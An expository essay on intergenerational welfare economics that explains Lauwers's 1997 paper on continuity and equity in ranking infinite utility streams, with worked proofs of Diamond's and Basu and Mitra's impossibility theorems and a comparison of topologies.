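# Lauwers (1997) on continuity and equity in ranking infinite utility streams

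## Ranking infinite futures: the problem up to Diamond's theorem of 1965

In 1997 the economist Luc Lauwers published "Continuity and equity with infinite horizons" in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*. The paper is about welfare economics, specifically how to compare possible futures by how well off each generation is in them. Decisions about saving, forests or the climate affect people who will live long after the decision, and nobody can name the last generation affected. Economists therefore often model the future as having no end, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off date. But principles that are easy to combine for finitely many generations can contradict one another for infinitely many. Peter Diamond published one such contradiction in 1965. Lauwers examines how far it depends on what it means for two infinite futures to be close to each other, a choice that looks purely technical.

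### Definitions

A *utility stream* is an infinite list (x1, x2, x3, ...) in which xt is the welfare level of generation t, here a number between 0 and 1. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) assumes that each generation lives for exactly one period and that the population stays constant. It treats xt as an average, so the model ignores inequality within a generation. Welfare levels are comparable across generations, so it makes sense to say that generation 5 is better off than generation 6.

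A *social welfare order* is a complete and transitive ranking of all the streams. Complete means that for any two streams x and y, x is better, y is better, or they are equally good. One example ranks streams by their infimum, the largest number that no generation's level falls below. A *social welfare function* gives each stream a real number, with better streams getting higher numbers. The infimum is such a function. Every social welfare function produces an order, but some orders cannot be represented by a function. The textbook example ranks two streams by the level of generation 1 and uses the level of generation 2 only to break ties.

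The debate turns on three conditions that one might want a ranking to meet.

"Equity" here means *finite anonymity*, a condition of equal treatment. It requires that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations leave a stream equally good. For example, (0, 1, 1/2, 1/2, ...) and (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, ...) are equally good because they differ only in which of the first two generations gets 0 and which gets 1.

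The restriction to finite reshuffles matters, as an example from Lauwers shows. In the first of two streams, 99 generations at level 1 are followed by one at 0, and the pattern repeats forever. In the second, one generation at 1 is followed by 99 at 0, also repeating forever. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so an infinite reshuffle turns either into the other. A condition that covered every reshuffle would make them equally good, even though 98 of every hundred generations are better off in the first stream and none are worse off.

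*Strong Pareto* requires one stream to rank strictly above another if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off. Thus (1, 1, 1, ...) beats (0, 1, 1, ...), even though only one generation gains. *Weak Pareto* requires a strict ranking only if every generation is better off. If no generation is worse off, the stream must rank at least as high. Under weak Pareto, (1, 1, 1, ...) must beat (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...), but it may tie with (0, 1, 1, ...).

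Finite anonymity and strong Pareto together settle some comparisons between streams. Strong Pareto alone does not rank (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, ...) against (0, 0.9, 1/2, 1/2, ...), because each is better for one generation. But finite anonymity makes the first stream exactly as good as (0, 1, 1/2, 1/2, ...), which swaps its first two levels, and strong Pareto ranks that stream above (0, 0.9, 1/2, 1/2, ...). Economists call the ranking that results from such comparisons the Suppes-Sen grading principle. It leaves many pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, ...), so it is far from a social welfare order.

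*Continuity* means that the ranking has no sudden jumps. If every stream in a converging sequence is at least as good as a stream y, so is the limit, and likewise for "at most as good". A ranking with a poverty line can violate this condition. Suppose all streams with some generation below 1/2 are equally bad, and all other streams are equally good. Then the stream (1/2 − 1/n, 1, 1, ...) is bad for every n ≥ 2, but the limit of these streams, (1/2, 1, 1, ...), is good.

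Which sequences converge depends on the *topology*, which specifies which streams count as close to one another. In the *sup topology*, the distance between two streams is the largest difference (strictly, the supremum of the differences) in any one generation, so two streams are close only if they are close in every generation. In the *product topology*, streams converge when each generation's level converges, however slowly this happens for distant generations. For example, as n grows, the streams with 0 for the first n generations and 1 ever after converge to (0, 0, 0, ...) in the product topology, because each generation eventually gets 0 and keeps it. They do not converge to it in the sup topology, because their distance from it is always 1.

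### Equal treatment and infinite totals

Henry Sidgwick (1907) argued for equal treatment in *The Methods of Ethics*, before any of this formal work. He thought it self-evident that, within a single life, "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He added that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Together, the two principles imply that a person's date of birth has no bearing on how much their happiness counts. Sidgwick allowed utilitarians one exception. They may give less weight to an action's effects on distant people, because those effects, and even the existence of those people, are less certain. A utility stream has no such uncertainty, because xt is the utility that generation t gets, so the exception does not apply.

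Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, put the same view into economics. He asked how much of its income a nation should save, assuming a community that lasts forever. He refused to discount later enjoyments against earlier ones, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination. He may have thought differently before then, since he said in an earlier after-dinner talk that the present value of the world's eventual cooling was almost nothing at compound interest (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*).

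Adding up welfare and preferring the larger total is the obvious way to treat generations equally, but it can fail when there are infinitely many of them. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) both have infinite totals, so comparing totals does not rank the first higher, even though every generation is twice as well off in it. It also does not rank (1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 1, ...), which is worse.

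Ramsey knew this, so he summed something else. He supposed that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and measured each path by its total shortfall from Bliss over all time. If Bliss is 1, then (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) has a total shortfall of 1 and (0, 0, 1, 1, ...) has a total shortfall of 2, so the first path ranks higher. Any path that reaches Bliss, or approaches it fast enough, ranks above every path that does not. This was enough for Ramsey because he wanted the best path, and a community that keeps saving can always get near Bliss eventually. But the method does not rank all streams. For example, it cannot rank the constant streams at 1/2 and 1/4 against each other, because both have infinite shortfalls.

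Equal treatment also required the living to save a large share of their income. On Ramsey's rule, the rate of saving times the marginal utility of money should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. With his illustrative figures, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which he conceded was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

### Koopmans's axioms and the discounted sum

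Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, came at the matter from the other side. He neither assumed discounting nor argued for it. He wrote down simple postulates about a utility function on infinite consumption programmes and proved that they imply impatience, a preference for having satisfactions earlier, at least for certain broad classes of programmes. In a version from 1972, which Lauwers's survey presents, five axioms on a social welfare order lead all the way to a formula:

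- Continuity: the order is continuous in the sup topology.
- Sensitivity: for at least one pair of streams that differ only in generation 1, the difference affects the ranking.
- Independence: when two streams differ only in generation 1, only in generations 1 and 2, or only from generation 2 onwards, the levels that they share have no influence on how they compare.
- Stationarity: if two streams give generation 1 the same level, then deleting that generation and moving everyone else forward one place leaves the comparison as it was.
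- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good for every generation never ranks lower.

Any order that meets all five ranks streams by a *discounted sum*,

(1 − α) × [g(x1) + α g(x2) + α² g(x3) + ...],

where g is a continuous function that never decreases and the discount factor α lies strictly between 0 and 1. If xt already measures welfare, g(xt) can simply be xt. Roughly, independence is what allows the value of a stream to break up into a separate term for each generation, and stationarity fixes the ratio between neighbouring weights at the same α throughout. A ratio of 1 or more would give a constant stream such as (1, 1, 1, ...) an infinite value, so α has to be smaller than 1.

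Stationarity is the most debatable of the five. The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates it with a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, and who must therefore also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Ramsey had seen the appeal of this requirement. In the calculations where he discounted the future, he kept the rate constant because, with a varying rate, people in 1928 and people in 2000 would disagree about how to weigh 2000 against 2050.

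The discounted sum is complete and easy to calculate, and it satisfies strong Pareto whenever g is strictly increasing. It violates finite anonymity, since it ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, ...). How much that matters depends on α. Alcantud (2012), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, gives an example with α = 0.95. In one stream, the first 14 generations have welfare 1 and everyone after them has 0. In the other, the first 14 have 0 and everyone after them has 1. The first stream ranks higher, because the first 14 generations carry a combined weight of 1 − 0.95^14, about 0.51, while the infinitely many others share the remaining 0.49. A factor closer to 1 only raises the number of generations needed to outweigh the rest of the future, to 69 for α = 0.99 and 693 for α = 0.999.

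Lauwers adds an example of a forest that can be managed in two ways. In the sustainable plan, every generation cuts moderately and has welfare 0.25. In the alternative, the first n generations hold back and have welfare 0.1, the next n cut at full capacity and have welfare 1, and then the forest is extinct and welfare is 0 forever. The sustainable plan has a discounted value of 0.25, while the alternative reaches about 0.30 with the best choice of n. With α = 0.95, the best n is 16, so the forest is gone after generation 32. The axioms also do not help in choosing α, and the choice has large effects. Lauwers cites figures from Fleurbaey and Zuber showing that a dollar invested for people in period 200 must return about 16 dollars to be worthwhile at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and about 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent.

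Koopmans himself was uneasy. In 1965, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he recalled that no utility function on all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy the other postulates, which he considered reasonable. His own growth model avoided discounting only by counting welfare per head. If one instead weights welfare by the size of an indefinitely growing population, positive discounting becomes unavoidable, which led him to suggest that an open-ended future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". Ten years later, in the Nobel lecture from which Lauwers quotes, he had come to accept denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption when providing it would require a great sacrifice from the present, calling this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

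There is a serious argument for discounting. Suppose that the first generation can make an investment which yields a small benefit in every later period. Without discounting, the total gain is infinite and the loss is finite, so almost any sacrifice by the first generation seems justified. Kenneth Arrow concluded that generations may recognise a duty to treat all generations equally without feeling compelled to sacrifice themselves completely. Lauwers replies that the argument assumes a future which never gets poorer. If growth gives way to decline, discounting takes from people who are already worse off and may no longer be a minor wrong.

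### Diamond's theorem

Up to this point someone who cared about equal treatment could simply reject one of Koopmans's axioms. Independence is an easy target, and Koopmans defended it as a way to make the problem tractable, not as a realistic assumption. Stationarity is no obvious requirement of justice either. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored how much impatience follows from several different sets of axioms, using both the product topology and the largest one-period difference. One of the results, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, needs neither independence nor stationarity:

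**Theorem.** No social welfare order on the streams with levels in [0, 1] satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity in the sup topology.

The proof rests on one cleverly chosen stream. It consists of blocks laid end to end, each of which climbs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, with steps half the size of those in the block before:

(0, 1), (0, 1/2, 1), (0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1), ...

Block k, for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., climbs in steps of 1/2^k. Without the inner brackets, the stream is u = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, ...). The stream v is the same as u except that its first 0 is raised to 1, so generation 1 is better off in v and nobody is worse off. The idea is to rearrange u, using finitely many swaps each time, into streams arbitrarily close to v.

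Take k = 2, whose block (0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1) occupies generations 6 to 10. Swap the 1 of generation 10 with the 0 of generation 1. The stream now starts with a 1, as v does, and the block has become (0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 0). Three more swaps between neighbours carry the stray 0 forward and turn the block into (0, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4). Call the result w2. From generation 11 onwards u, w2 and v are identical, so the first ten generations contain every difference:

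| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Gap between w2 and v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Compared with u, generation 1 has gained one unit and four later generations have each lost a quarter of a unit. The largest gap between w2 and v is 1/4.

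The same method works for every later block. We swap the final 1 of block k with generation 1's 0, then move that 0 to the front of the block. This takes 2^k swaps and leaves everyone in the block except its first member one step below their level in v. The resulting stream wk is therefore at a distance of 1/2^k from v. For k = 10, there are 1,024 swaps and the largest gap is 1/1024.

The contradiction now takes four steps.

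1. By finite anonymity, with transitivity to link the swaps, wk is exactly as good as u for every k.
2. As k grows, the distance 1/2^k shrinks to 0, so the streams w1, w2, w3, ... converge to v in the sup topology.
3. By continuity, since every wk is at most as good as u, the limit v is at most as good as u.
4. By strong Pareto, v is strictly better than u.

Steps 3 and 4 cannot both hold, which proves the theorem.

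Every level that occurs in u occurs there infinitely often, and the same is true of v, so v is a rearrangement of u, but one that takes infinitely many moves. Finite anonymity does not cover such a rearrangement. Continuity extends the tie from the finite rearrangements to the infinite one, and so conflicts with strong Pareto, much as the condition covering every reshuffle did in the example of the 99 happy generations.

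The four steps do not use completeness, so the theorem also applies to rankings that leave some pairs of streams uncompared, provided they meet the same three conditions. The proof does require finely graded welfare levels. If welfare could only be 0 or 1, any two different streams would be at distance 1 in the sup topology. Every convergent sequence would then eventually be constant, and every ranking would satisfy continuity.

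A ranking can satisfy two of the conditions if it gives up the third. The infimum treats generations equally and is continuous in the sup topology, but it ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) no higher than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), which is a drastic failure of strong Pareto. The discounted sum (with g(xt) = xt) satisfies strong Pareto and continuity but not equal treatment. Continuity seems the easiest of the three to give up, since it is the only one without an evident ethical meaning, but Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that even without it, no social welfare function satisfies the other two. Lauwers (1997) considers a less drastic option, which is to keep continuity and change how distance is measured. The convergence in step 2 depends on measuring distance by the largest gap. If one adds up the gaps instead, the 2^k gaps of 1/2^k sum to 1 for every k, so the rearranged streams never get any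 closer to v.

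## Lauwers's paper of 1997: how the choice of distance decides what continuity demands

Economists knew before 1997 that continuity is a substantial assumption when the future has no end. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, sought conditions under which a ranking can treat infinitely many generations equally. Alcantud quotes his remark that continuity is then more than a mathematical assumption and "also reflects a value judgement". Continuity involves little such judgement with finitely many generations. If there are ten, the sum of the gaps between two streams is at most ten times the largest gap, so the sum shrinks to 0 whenever the largest gap does, and measuring distance either way gives the same convergent sequences. This no longer holds with infinitely many generations, as the rearranged streams in the proof of Diamond's theorem show.

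In *Myopic Economic Agents* (1978, published in *Econometrica* in 1981), Brown and Lewis identified one value judgement that continuity can contain. Someone who prefers stream x to stream y is myopic if they still prefer x after y receives an improvement that begins far enough in the future. Suppose x gives every generation 0.5 and y gives every generation 0.4, and y then improves to 1 for every generation after generation n. A planner who uses the discounted sum with α = 0.95 prefers the improved stream if n is 34 or less, but prefers x if n is 35 or more, even though infinitely many generations get only half as much in x. Brown and Lewis call a topology myopic if every complete ranking that is continuous under it is myopic. Anyone who assumes continuity under such a topology therefore also assumes a form of impatience, perhaps without noticing.

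Raut (1986), in *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces*, traces the idea, which is older than its name, to Koopmans. Raut credits Diamond with proving that rankings that satisfy monotonicity and are continuous in the product topology must show "eventual impatience".

Campbell found a sharper conflict in *Impossibility theorems and infinite horizon planning* (1985). He used a distance under which two streams are close if they agree exactly for a long initial stretch. As Alcantud reports the theorem, a ranking that is continuous in this sense and treats generations equally must be indifferent between all streams. The theorem assumes no Pareto condition, so giving up strong Pareto does not avoid the conflict.

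### Five distances

In *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, Lauwers (1997) concluded that infinite-dimensional spaces, such as the set of utility streams, have no natural topology, so the content of continuity is "manipulable". He compares topologies rather than presenting a single impossibility theorem. He takes three properties that one might want (effectiveness, l1-summability and equity) and looks for the topology that suits each, and the answers differ.

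Someone who is free to choose the topology can decide in advance whether continuity will exclude a given ranking. An extreme case from Lauwers's survey of 2014 shows how such manipulation could work. In the discrete topology, as in the sup topology when welfare can only be 0 or 1, a sequence converges only if it eventually stops changing, so every ranking is continuous. At the opposite extreme, if every sequence converged to every stream, only complete indifference would be continuous. In general, fewer sequences converge in a larger topology, so more rankings are continuous.

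Lauwers compares five distances between streams x and y. In the table, dk is the size of the difference between xk and yk, and "largest" again means the supremum. The last two columns give the distance from (0, 0, 0, ...) to each of two test streams. In the first, generation n gets one unit of welfare and everyone else gets nothing, and in the second, every generation gets 1/n.

| Distance | Formula | One unit for generation n | 1/n for every generation |
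|---|---|---|---|
| Product | d1/2 + d2/4 + d3/8 + ... | 1/2^n | 1/n |
| Strict | largest of d1, d2/2, d3/3, ... | 1/n | 1/n |
| Sup | largest of d1, d2, d3, ... | 1 | 1/n |
| Svensson's | d1 + d2 + d3 + ..., capped at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Campbell's | 1/k, where k is the first generation whose levels differ | 1/n | 1 |

As n grows, the single unit approaches the zero stream under the product, strict and Campbell distances, so a benefit can become negligible merely by coming late. This does not happen under the sup and Svensson distances. The last column shows a benefit that everyone shares and that becomes tiny. It approaches the zero stream under the product, strict and sup distances, but under the Svensson and Campbell distances it stays as far from it as any stream can be. Only the sup distance gives, in both columns, the answer an impartial observer would probably want.

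The product and strict topologies coincide on utility streams with levels between 0 and 1, so they impose the same continuity condition. Suppose that every generation's level converges, and that we want a strict distance of less than 1/100. For generations after the hundredth, the gaps are at most 1 and the formula divides them by more than 100, so the results are always below 1/100. The first hundred generations are finitely many, so at some point all their gaps are small enough. Conversely, if the strict distance shrinks to 0, so does each generation's gap.

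They differ on the space of all bounded streams, where there is no common ceiling on welfare levels. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo, 2026) gives the fuller definition that the strict topology needs there. Streams converge to a limit if their largest weighted gap from it shrinks to 0 for every choice of weights that tend to 0, not just for the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... The strict topology then equals the Mackey topology, which Brown and Lewis proved to be the largest locally convex myopic topology.

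### Finding a best option

Effectiveness appears to concern whether a continuous ranking has a best option. Andrade and colleagues, citing Lauwers, attribute the product topology's advantage to compactness. A set of streams is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set, and a continuous ranking always has a best element in a compact set. The streams with levels between 0 and 1 form a compact set in the product topology. They are not compact in the sup topology, because the streams that give one unit to a single generation and nothing to the others all lie at distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence converges.

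Suppose, for example, that a community owns a cask of wine that improves with age. If generation n opens it, that generation gets 1 − 1/n and everyone else gets 0. Any ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto also satisfies the Suppes-Sen grading principle, so it places opening the cask in generation n + 1 above opening it in generation n. There is no best option, because waiting one more generation is always better, but if every generation waits, nobody gets anything.

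In the product topology these streams converge to (0, 0, 0, ...), the stream in which the cask stays shut, and they form a compact set together with that limit. A ranking that is continuous in the product topology must therefore have a best stream in the set. For the discounted sum with α = 0.95, it is the one in which the cask is opened in generation 5. Smaller topologies have more compact sets, and the product topology is the smallest of the five, which explains why Lauwers finds it the most favourable for effectiveness. But the discounted sum yields a best date only because it gives less weight to later drinkers.

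### Weights with a finite total

A rule is linear if the value of a sum of two streams is the sum of their values. A linear rule is l1-summable if it is a weighted sum a1x1 + a2x2 + a3x3 + ... and the absolute values of its weights have a finite sum. According to Lauwers, the strict topology is the largest topology under which every continuous linear rule is l1-summable.

The product topology is even more restrictive on the space of all bounded streams. Andrade and colleagues point out that a continuous linear rule must then give weight 0 to all but finitely many generations. Their example is a rule that gives generations 1, 2, 3, ... the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... A stream with 0 for the first k generations and 2^k for everyone afterwards has value 1 for every k. As k grows, these streams converge in the product topology to (0, 0, 0, ...), which has value 0, so the rule is discontinuous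 in that topology. It is continuous in the strict topology, where the streams do not converge. The example cannot arise if utility levels are capped at 1.

The sup topology, by contrast, allows linear rules that are not weighted sums. One kind assigns every convergent stream its limit. Such a rule gives (1, 1, 1, ...) the value 1, although it gives the value 0 to any stream with one unit for a single generation and nothing for the others. Lauwers notes in his survey that rules of this kind defined on all bounded streams are non-constructible, so nobody can give an explicit example.

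Economists had a practical reason to exclude these rules. A system of prices is a linear rule, and prices are hard to make sense of if a perpetual supply of bread is valuable but the bread of any particular year is worthless. Impatience also helps a market to reach equilibrium. Raut recounts Araujo's 1985 theorem that, for any topology larger than the Mackey topology, up to and including the sup topology, some two-person exchange economy has no competitive equilibrium. Suppose that one person cares only about the long-run limit, and the other puts a positive, summable weight on every period. The first loses nothing by giving up consumption in any finite number of periods, and the second gains by receiving it. They can go on trading until the first has nothing left at any date, which is worse for that person than never having traded.

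This is a good reason to assume impatient consumers in a model of markets, but it has little bearing on how much a distant generation ought to count. Lauwers's comparison helps because it separates what makes a topology convenient from what makes it fair.

### The conflict with equal treatment

For linear rules, summable weights conflict with equity. Finite anonymity makes a unit for generation 1 exactly as good as a unit for any other generation, so all the weights are equal. Infinitely many equal weights have a finite total only if each of them is 0, and then every stream has value 0.

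The same thing happens to rankings that do not come from a linear rule. An example for the product topology starts with a stream in which only finitely many generations have nonzero utility, such as (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0, ...).

1. Move the block (0.8, 0.3) to generations 11 and 12, then to generations 101 and 102, and so on. Each move takes finitely many swaps, so by finite anonymity all these streams are equally good.
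2. As the block moves later, each generation's level eventually becomes 0 and stays there. The streams therefore converge to (0, 0, 0, ...), and by continuity (0.8, 0.3, 0, 0, ...) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, ...).
3. Now take any stream x at all, and cut it off after generation m by giving everyone later 0. By the previous steps the shortened stream is as good as (0, 0, 0, ...).
4. As m grows, the shortened streams converge to x. By continuity x is also as good as (0, 0, 0, ...).

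Every stream therefore ties with every other. The argument uses no Pareto condition and does not assume that the ranking is complete. It also works for the strict topology on all bounded streams and for Campbell's distance, because under both a change to a bounded stream becomes negligible if it starts late enough. Diamond's theorem leaves those who require sup-continuity a choice between equity and strong Pareto, but under these topologies equity alone makes all streams tie.

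In *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, Shinotsuka (1997) proved a parallel theorem for the Mackey topology. He requires only that strict preference be asymmetric, meaning that two streams are never each better than the other. The only such relation that satisfies both equity and continuity is the trivial one, in which no stream is better than any other. Shinotsuka does not assume transitivity, but the illustration above needs it to link the swaps, and Campbell's theorem assumes a version of it for strict preference.

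Campbell's result goes further in another respect, because on streams with levels between 0 and 1 he obtains the conflict from a weaker continuity condition. Every sequence of such streams that converges under his distance also converges in the Mackey topology, but not the other way round. On the space of all bounded streams, neither condition implies the other. Shinotsuka also derived an impossibility from a kind of myopia that he defined in terms of the ranking itself. This suggests that the conflict comes from disregarding late changes, and that topology is only one way to build that disregard into a theory.

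*Equity and Continuity with a Continuum of Generations* shows that the conflict also arises when generations form a continuum, like the points on a line. In that setting, no relation satisfies all four conditions of equal treatment, Mackey continuity, asymmetry and non-triviality, but any three of them are compatible.

### Equity and the sup topology

Lauwers concludes that the aim of equity leads to the sup topology. Andrade and colleagues take him to argue that only topologies at least as large as the sup topology can accommodate equity. This is too strong if taken literally, because some smaller topologies can too. For example, one could take the product distance and add the long-run gap between the two streams (the limit superior of d1, d2, d3, ...). The resulting topology is smaller than the sup topology, and the distance made by one extra unit for generation n still shrinks toward zero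 as n grows. But ranking streams by their limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which a stream keeps returning, is continuous under this topology and treats all generations equally.

However, that ranking ignores what happens to any finite number of generations. It has to, because steps 1 and 2 of the illustration apply whenever the topology treats a finite block of welfare as shrinking toward zero as it is moved to later generations. An equitable and continuous ranking must then give the block no value. In the sup topology the block does not shrink, and an equitable and continuous ranking can respond to a change in a single generation's welfare.

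The infimum rule, which ranks streams by their lowest level, does respond. It places (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) below (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), and would do the same if the deprived generation lived a million periods from now. The rule is equitable because swapping levels between generations leaves the lowest one unchanged. It is continuous in the sup topology because the infimum cannot change by more than the largest change in any generation's level. It is not continuous in the product topology, where the streams with 1 for the first n generations and 0 afterwards converge to (1, 1, 1, ...) as n grows, but their infimum is 0 for every n.

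The sup topology permits equity without requiring it, since the discounted sum is continuous under it too. Lauwers (1996), in *Rawlsian equity and generalised utilitarianism with an infinite population*, gives axioms for both rules. He bases the infimum rule on anonymity and the discounted sum on strong Pareto. ("Rawlsian" refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off.)

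The two rules also need different information about welfare. The infimum rule requires only comparisons of who is better off than whom, so squaring every level leaves its ranking unchanged. The discounted sum also depends on the sizes of gains and losses. With α = 1/2, it is 0.45 for (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, ...) and 0.40 for (0.8, 0, 0, 0, ...). After squaring the levels, the sums are 0.27 and 0.32, which reverses the order.

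The infimum rule gives up sensitivity for fairness, and it violates weak Pareto as well as strong Pareto. Lauwers's survey compares (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) with (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). Every generation is better off in the first stream, but both streams have infimum 0, so the rule ranks them equal.

Svensson's distance, whose topology is larger still, allows an order that is equitable, continuous and strongly Paretian. But continuity then excludes much less. Suppose a ranking has just two classes, with all streams with an infinite total above all streams with a finite total. The stream that gives everyone 1/n is then in the upper class, however large n is, while (0, 0, 0, ...) is in the lower one. This violates continuity in the sup topology, because the streams converge to (0, 0, 0, ...) as n grows. Under Svensson's distance they stay at distance 1 from it, and the ranking counts as continuous.

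## Basu and Mitra, 2003, and after: the conflict without continuity

Lauwers kept continuity and varied the distance used to define it, whereas Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003). They regarded it as a technical axiom and asked how much of Diamond's conflict remains without it. They still required a social welfare function, which assigns a number to every stream.

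**Theorem 1.** If there are at least two possible welfare levels, no social welfare function satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

The theorem holds even with exactly two utility levels. Every ranking is then continuous in the sup topology, so assuming continuity rules out no rankings and Diamond's proof does not work.

### Running out of numbers

Suppose that W is a social welfare function on streams of zeros and ones, and that it satisfies both conditions.

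1. List the rational numbers strictly between 0 and 1 as r1, r2, r3, ..., for example 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, ... This pairs every generation with a rational number.
2. For each real number z between 0 and 1, let a(z) be the stream that gives generation n the level 1 if rn is less than z, and 0 otherwise. If z is less than t, every generation with a 1 in a(z) also has a 1 in a(t). Infinitely many further generations have a 1 in a(t) only, because infinitely many rationals lie between z and t.
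3. Let b(z) be a(z) with its first 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W(b(z)) is greater than W(a(z)), so there is an interval I(z) of real numbers between the two.
4. If z is less than t, then W(b(z)) is less than W(a(t)). The whole of I(z) therefore lies below the whole of I(t), and no two of the intervals overlap.
5. There is one such interval for every real number between 0 and 1, which makes uncountably many. But each interval contains a rational number, and disjoint intervals contain different ones. The rationals can be put in a list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so this is a contradiction.

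Step 4 is where equal treatment comes in. Take z = 0.3 and t = 0.45:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its rational number | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| a(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b(0.3), generations 1 and 2 swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
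| a(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Strong Pareto alone cannot compare b(0.3) with a(0.45), because generation 1 is better off in b(0.3). After the swap, no generation is better off than in a(0.45), and generation 7 and infinitely many later generations are worse off, so strong Pareto ranks the swapped stream below a(0.45). Finite anonymity makes the swapped stream exactly as good as b(0.3), so W(b(0.3)) is less than W(a(0.45)). The same kind of swap works whenever the raised generation has a 0 in a(t). If it has a 1 there, no swap is needed.

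Alcantud notes that the proof resembles the standard proof that lexicographic rankings have no social welfare function. In the earlier example, the order looks at generation 1 and uses generation 2 only to break ties. For each level z of generation 1, a social welfare function would have to assign different numbers to streams that begin (z, 0) and (z, 1), and the intervals between those numbers could not overlap for different values of z. Again, there would be more intervals than the real line can hold. Lauwers had used this fact in another 1997 paper to show that no social welfare function combines strong Pareto with "non-substitution", under which a permanent gain for everyone after generation 1 outweighs any loss to generation 1.

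For complete rankings, Diamond's theorem follows from Theorem 1. If an order on streams with levels in [0, 1] satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous in the sup topology, each stream is exactly as good as some constant stream. Assigning each stream the level of that constant stream gives a social welfare function for the order, so by Theorem 1 the order cannot treat generations equally.

### Monotonicity in place of continuity

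Basu and Mitra's second theorem allows levels anywhere in [0, 1], and its proof of the impossibility is much closer to Diamond's. Pareto-type monotonicity provides as much continuity as his argument needs. Diamond's streams u and v differ only in generation 1, which has 0 in u and 1 in v. The argument can use these streams and the rearrangements wk of u, which are never more than 1/2^k below v.

We halve all the levels to leave room, then add the same amount s, between 0 and 1/2, to every generation. We call the results u(s), v(s) and wk(s). As s grows, everyone in v(s) becomes better off, so W(v(s)) never falls. A function of one variable that never falls can jump at only countably many points, so we can fix an s at which W(v(s)) does not jump.

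Every generation is better off in wk(s) than in v(s − 1/2^k), so W(wk(s)) is at least W(v(s − 1/2^k)). As k grows, W(v(s − 1/2^k)) approaches W(v(s)), because there is no jump at s. By finite anonymity, W(wk(s)) equals W(u(s)) for every k. Hence W(u(s)) is at least W(v(s)). This contradicts strong Pareto, because the two streams differ only in that generation 1 is better off in v(s).

The argument uses two consequences of strong Pareto: a gain for a single generation raises the value of a stream, and a gain for everyone does not lower it. Both are needed, because a function that is unchanged by finite swaps can satisfy either one alone. The constant function satisfies the second. For the first, Alcantud reports a construction that Basu and Mitra published in 2007. They put two streams in the same class if they differ in only finitely many generations, choose one representative from each class,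 and define the value of a stream as the sum of its differences from its representative. That sum has finitely many nonzero terms, a finite swap leaves it unchanged, and any single gain raises it. By the argument above, however, the function must give some streams a lower value than others in which everyone is worse off. This makes it undesirable, and it is also unusable because there is no rule for choosing the representatives.

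### Orders that nobody can write down

A planner can choose between futures without assigning them numbers. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021) point out in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* that no social welfare function represents the lexicographic order, yet anyone can use that order to compare any two streams. Perhaps an equitable and strongly Paretian ranking could also be usable without such a function.

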